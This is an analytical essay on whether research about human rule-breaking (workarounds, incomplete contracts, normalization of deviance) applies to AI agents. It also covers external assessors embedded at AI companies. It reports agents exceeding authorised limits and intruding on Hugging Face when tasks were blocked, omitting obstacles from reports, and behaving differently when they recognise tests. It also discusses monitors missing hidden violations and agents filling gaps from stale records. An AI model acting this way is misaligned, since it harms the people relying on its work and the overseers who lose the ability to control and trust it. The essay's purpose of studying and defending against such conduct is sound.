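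These are rates per session, so they can't be compared directly with rates per task or per action. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to break a rule than one that fixes a single line of code. The rates also cover only two kinds of misbehaviour and don't include overeagerness, which users complain about most.

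## Deciding what carries over from people to AI agents

Researchers have studied rule-breaking by nurses, clerks and teachers for decades, but AI agents that can work alone for a day are very new. An assessor with little data on an agent may therefore want to borrow findings about people. A finding carries over only if the cause of the behaviour in people also operates in the agent, so the assessor has to check each similarity separately.

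### Blocked tasks

Employees at the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied turned to unofficial methods when security blocked their work, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 when they could not solve test tasks.

The causes may differ. The employees had work to finish, while the models had been through training that reinforced similar cheating. If training is the main cause, a developer can reduce the behaviour by changing the training, without removing whatever blocks the task. A hospital doesn't have that option, because it can't train nurses not to care when a patient has no medicine.

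There is some evidence that developers can do this. OpenAI built a test from the July incident, with hard or impossible tasks and without the safeguards in its public products. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. A blocked task therefore doesn't force an agent to break rules. The human evidence is a good guide to where agents are likely to go wrong, but it is unreliable for estimating how often they will.

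Researchers could test whether an approved way to stop helps agents as well as people by giving agents the same impossible tasks twice, once with credit for stopping to report the problem and once without. If the agents break far fewer rules when they can get this credit, the explanation drawn from people fits agents too.

### Rules that cannot foresee every case

A **complete contingent contract** would state what a worker gets for every action in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that people can rarely write one, and that AI designers have the same difficulty specifying a system's goals. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 looks complete, but it omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled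 collecting points without finishing the race.

People fill gaps in contracts with implied terms. Suppose someone is hired to carry boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system has to learn to predict how a particular community would judge an act.

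This similarity carries over from people to agents better than the others, because it depends on the limits of whoever writes the rules. But agents have changed since 2018. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and most can explain why a worker should avoid the vase. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and the assistant that removed a stranger from a fitness-class waiting list had clearly missed an implied term.

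A tester could add something easily damaged to many ordinary tasks without mentioning it in the instructions, count how often the agent damages it, and separately ask the same model what it ought to do. If the model answers correctly but still does the damage, explaining the rule further is unlikely to help.

### Supervisors who get used to shortcuts

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can come to accept a danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The designers had expected no damage to these seals, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made further damage look more normal. Vaughan called this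 the **normalization of deviance**.

The supervisors in Udaipur presumably knew they were excusing absent nurses, but the engineers Vaughan studied mostly believed they were following proper procedure. A search for dishonest staff would therefore have missed the problem among the engineers.

Her explanation applies directly to the people who build and run agents, since they decide what counts as an incident. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Suppose a team stops a training run the first time an agent opens a file outside its task. By the tenth time, nothing bad has happened, and the team records it as a known quirk. An outsider could check for this change in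 standards by regrading old and new incident reports with the dates removed. If the company had graded similar incidents more leniently over time, its standards had probably slipped.

The explanation fits the agent itself less well, because an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't remember that a shortcut worked last week. Training can still make a successful shortcut more common within a single run, without any supervisor getting used to it.

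### Effort, punishment and copies

Friction deters people because they want to avoid effort. An agent doesn't get bored or want to go home. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's report of "tens of thousands of automated actions" by OpenAI's models. At one action a minute, 20,000 actions would take a person 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

Agents do use computing power, which their operators can limit. But Jiang, Luo and Tang propose that the pressure to break a rule rises as an agent's resources run out. If they are right, a slow approval process could make an agent more likely to take the forbidden route. Researchers could test this by adding steps to the approved and forbidden routes separately. Until they do, if a control works mainly because evasion is tedious, an assessor should treat it as untested against agents.

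Findings about punishment carry over even less. An agent has no wages, career or friendships to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such outside penalties would be hard to transfer to AI, but they see a natural counterpart to guilt, in which a designer attaches a loss to any act that people would judge wrongful. Training can similarly change what an agent tends to do without giving it anything to fear, but it can correct only the acts that somebody detects. If a monitor misses the best-hidden violations, training may leave those in place, just as an audit may leave a hospital with only its most careful snoopers. Punishment still works on the companies that build and use agents, because they have money and customers to lose.

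People also tend to fail at different times. Suppose each of 200 nurses independently has a 1% chance of misusing a record on a given day. The hospital will average two cases a day and will see more than seven on only about one day in 1,000. Two hundred copies of one model could have the same average but misuse no records for 99 days and 200 on the hundredth, when a software update creates a situation that they all mishandle. A team that can investigate two cases a day could not handle 200.

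Copies don't always act alike. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the July intrusion, while others with similar instructions carried on. To measure how alike copies act, a tester could run 20 blocked tasks 50 times each. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 runs break a rule. If the violations are evenly spread, each task will have two or three, but if all 50 come from the same task, any copy that meets that situation will probably break a rule. The developer can then correct every copy with one update, which is much easier than changing the habits of 200 nurses.

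### Local knowledge and full records

Many human workarounds succeed because the person knows something the rule-maker did not. A nurse can see that two 5 mg tablets can replace one 10 mg tablet, and can walk down the corridor to check whether an emergency is real. An agent may have only the files and messages it was given, so it may have to take a user's word that something is urgent.

An assessor should not assume that agents' workarounds are beneficial as often as nurses' are. A fair comparison would mix overrides by people and by agents, hide who made each one, and ask experienced staff which they would have approved. Even an override that was a mistake can show that a rule needs fixing. If the same block repeatedly stops agents doing legitimate work, it is probably in the wrong place.

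Developers can study an agent far more closely than a hospital can study a nurse. They can repeat a test thousands of times, retrain the model and test it again, and they can keep far more detailed records than those in a hospital log. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning, and requires an alignment test before internal use.

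These methods work less well on a model that recognises tests. Apollo Research, quoted in Transformer, concluded that GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of being tested that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Apollo was describing its own tests, but its conclusion is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's 0% as well. Reviewers also learn less from complete records if the model writes down less of its reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

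### A nurse and an agent refused the same record

Suppose a hospital moves a nurse to another ward for the night and asks her to list the medicines a patient will take home. Nobody has updated her permissions, so she can't open the patient's record. In a second hospital, a software agent is given the same task and is also denied access to the record.

| | Nurse | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to carry on regardless | Borrow a colleague's login, or ask someone to read the record aloud | Use access meant for another task, or fill the gaps from older documents |
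| Ways to stop openly | Phone the help desk or tell the doctor | Report the refusal and hand over an unfinished list |
| Reasons to get round the block | The patient is waiting, and she will have to explain the delay | Its training may have rewarded finished work |
| Reasons to respect the block | Her job, her licence and the patient's privacy | Its instructions, and whatever its training taught it about limits |
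| What a good system offers | Logged emergency access, and a quick correction to her permissions | A person to ask, credit for stopping, and a quick correction to its permissions |

Filling the gaps from older documents could be the most dangerous choice in the table. If a doctor stopped a blood thinner yesterday, last month's letter will still include it. An agent that relied on the letter would produce a list that looks complete but wrongly includes the drug, without having opened any forbidden file.

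The nurse should have emergency access, but the agent should not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give "finishing the job even if the principal locks her out" as an example of an obligation that no reasonable contract implies. By that standard, the agent has no duty to continue once the hospital denies it access to the record. Besides her duty to the hospital, the nurse has a duty to the patient that continues even if she is locked out of the computer. She can also examine the patient, judge how urgent the need is and answer for her decision afterward. If the agent could declare an emergency, so could every copy of it, and a misleading message that fooled one copy might open thousands of records.

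This carries a risk for patients, because there may be nobody to answer the agent's request at three in the morning, and a patient could be left waiting for an important list. The hospital can reduce that risk by sending the request to a nurse on duty, who can open the record with her own emergency access if the patient really needs it.

### Remedies for both

#### Reporting an obstacle

Agents don't always mention that something has stopped them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

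This is encouraging because instructions are easy to add. Repeating the rules did not help GPT-4o in Jiang and Tang's tests, but that is a much older model, and the tasks may also explain the difference. GPT-4o often had to give up its goal in those tests to follow the rule, while an agent that mentions a missing file can still do the rest of the work.

A developer can also give credit for an honest report, but the amount matters. Suppose an agent in training scores 1 for apparent success, 0 for failure and *r* for reporting that it is stuck. If it keeps to the rules, its chance of finishing a hard but possible task is *p*. A workaround has a chance *q* of passing as success. If training favours whatever scores best, the agent will learn to report an impossible task only if *r* is greater than *q*, and to keep trying at the possible one only if *r* is less than *p*. The credit therefore has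 to satisfy:

*q* < *r* < *p*

If *p* is 30% and a workaround passes 60% of the time, no amount of credit will work. If better checks reduce *q* to 10%, any credit between 0.1 and 0.3 will work. The same applies to people. If a hospital thanks nurses for reporting blocks but never looks for borrowed logins, reporting becomes more attractive, though borrowing a login may still be easier.

The number of reports an agent makes is a poor measure of its honesty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that an agent shares its designer's aims, because a misaligned agent has more to lose from being corrected. But they warn that such an agent could ask about harmless matters and stay silent about the rest. A tester should instead place known obstacles in a set of tasks and count how many the agent reports.

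#### Fewer needless blocks and better exceptions

Reports are useful only if somebody has time to read them. Suppose an agent prepares 300 medicine lists a day and the system wrongly denies it access to 2% of the records. At three minutes per report, a clerk needs 18 minutes a day. If the rate is 40%, the clerk needs six hours and will soon start approving requests without reading them. Correcting the permissions would help the nurse too.

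Logged exceptions carry over to AI agents, but when a person approves an exception for an agent, the log should name that person as well as the agent, so that a reviewer has someone to ask. When a nurse opens a record in an emergency, the log already shows who judged that it was necessary.

#### Checks by outsiders

Employees who review their own company's agents have a conflict of interest because a bad finding can delay a product. The health officials in Udaipur had a similar conflict. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside assessors would work inside the company.

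Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, but it decides what falls into them.

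Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, so readers who can't fully check those conclusions know how much they have to take on trust.

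OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people will spend four months on Apollo's pilot, examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone could detect it (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

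Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because Apollo traces the July incident to a stage long before a model's release. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the unredacted report, and its members can press for changes even when the public can't see the reasons.

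Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

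The access limits matter most for detecting normalized deviance. A team that has come to see a warning as routine may leave it out of a formal incident report but mention it in a message to a colleague. An assessor who can read only the documents on an agreed list could easily miss it.

Assessors who take no money can still depend on the company for access. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, and the details are not final, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but American bank examiners work for regulators, and a bank can't send them away or decide what they may see. The AI companies invited their assessors and will decide what to do about the findings. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding,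 access and independence.
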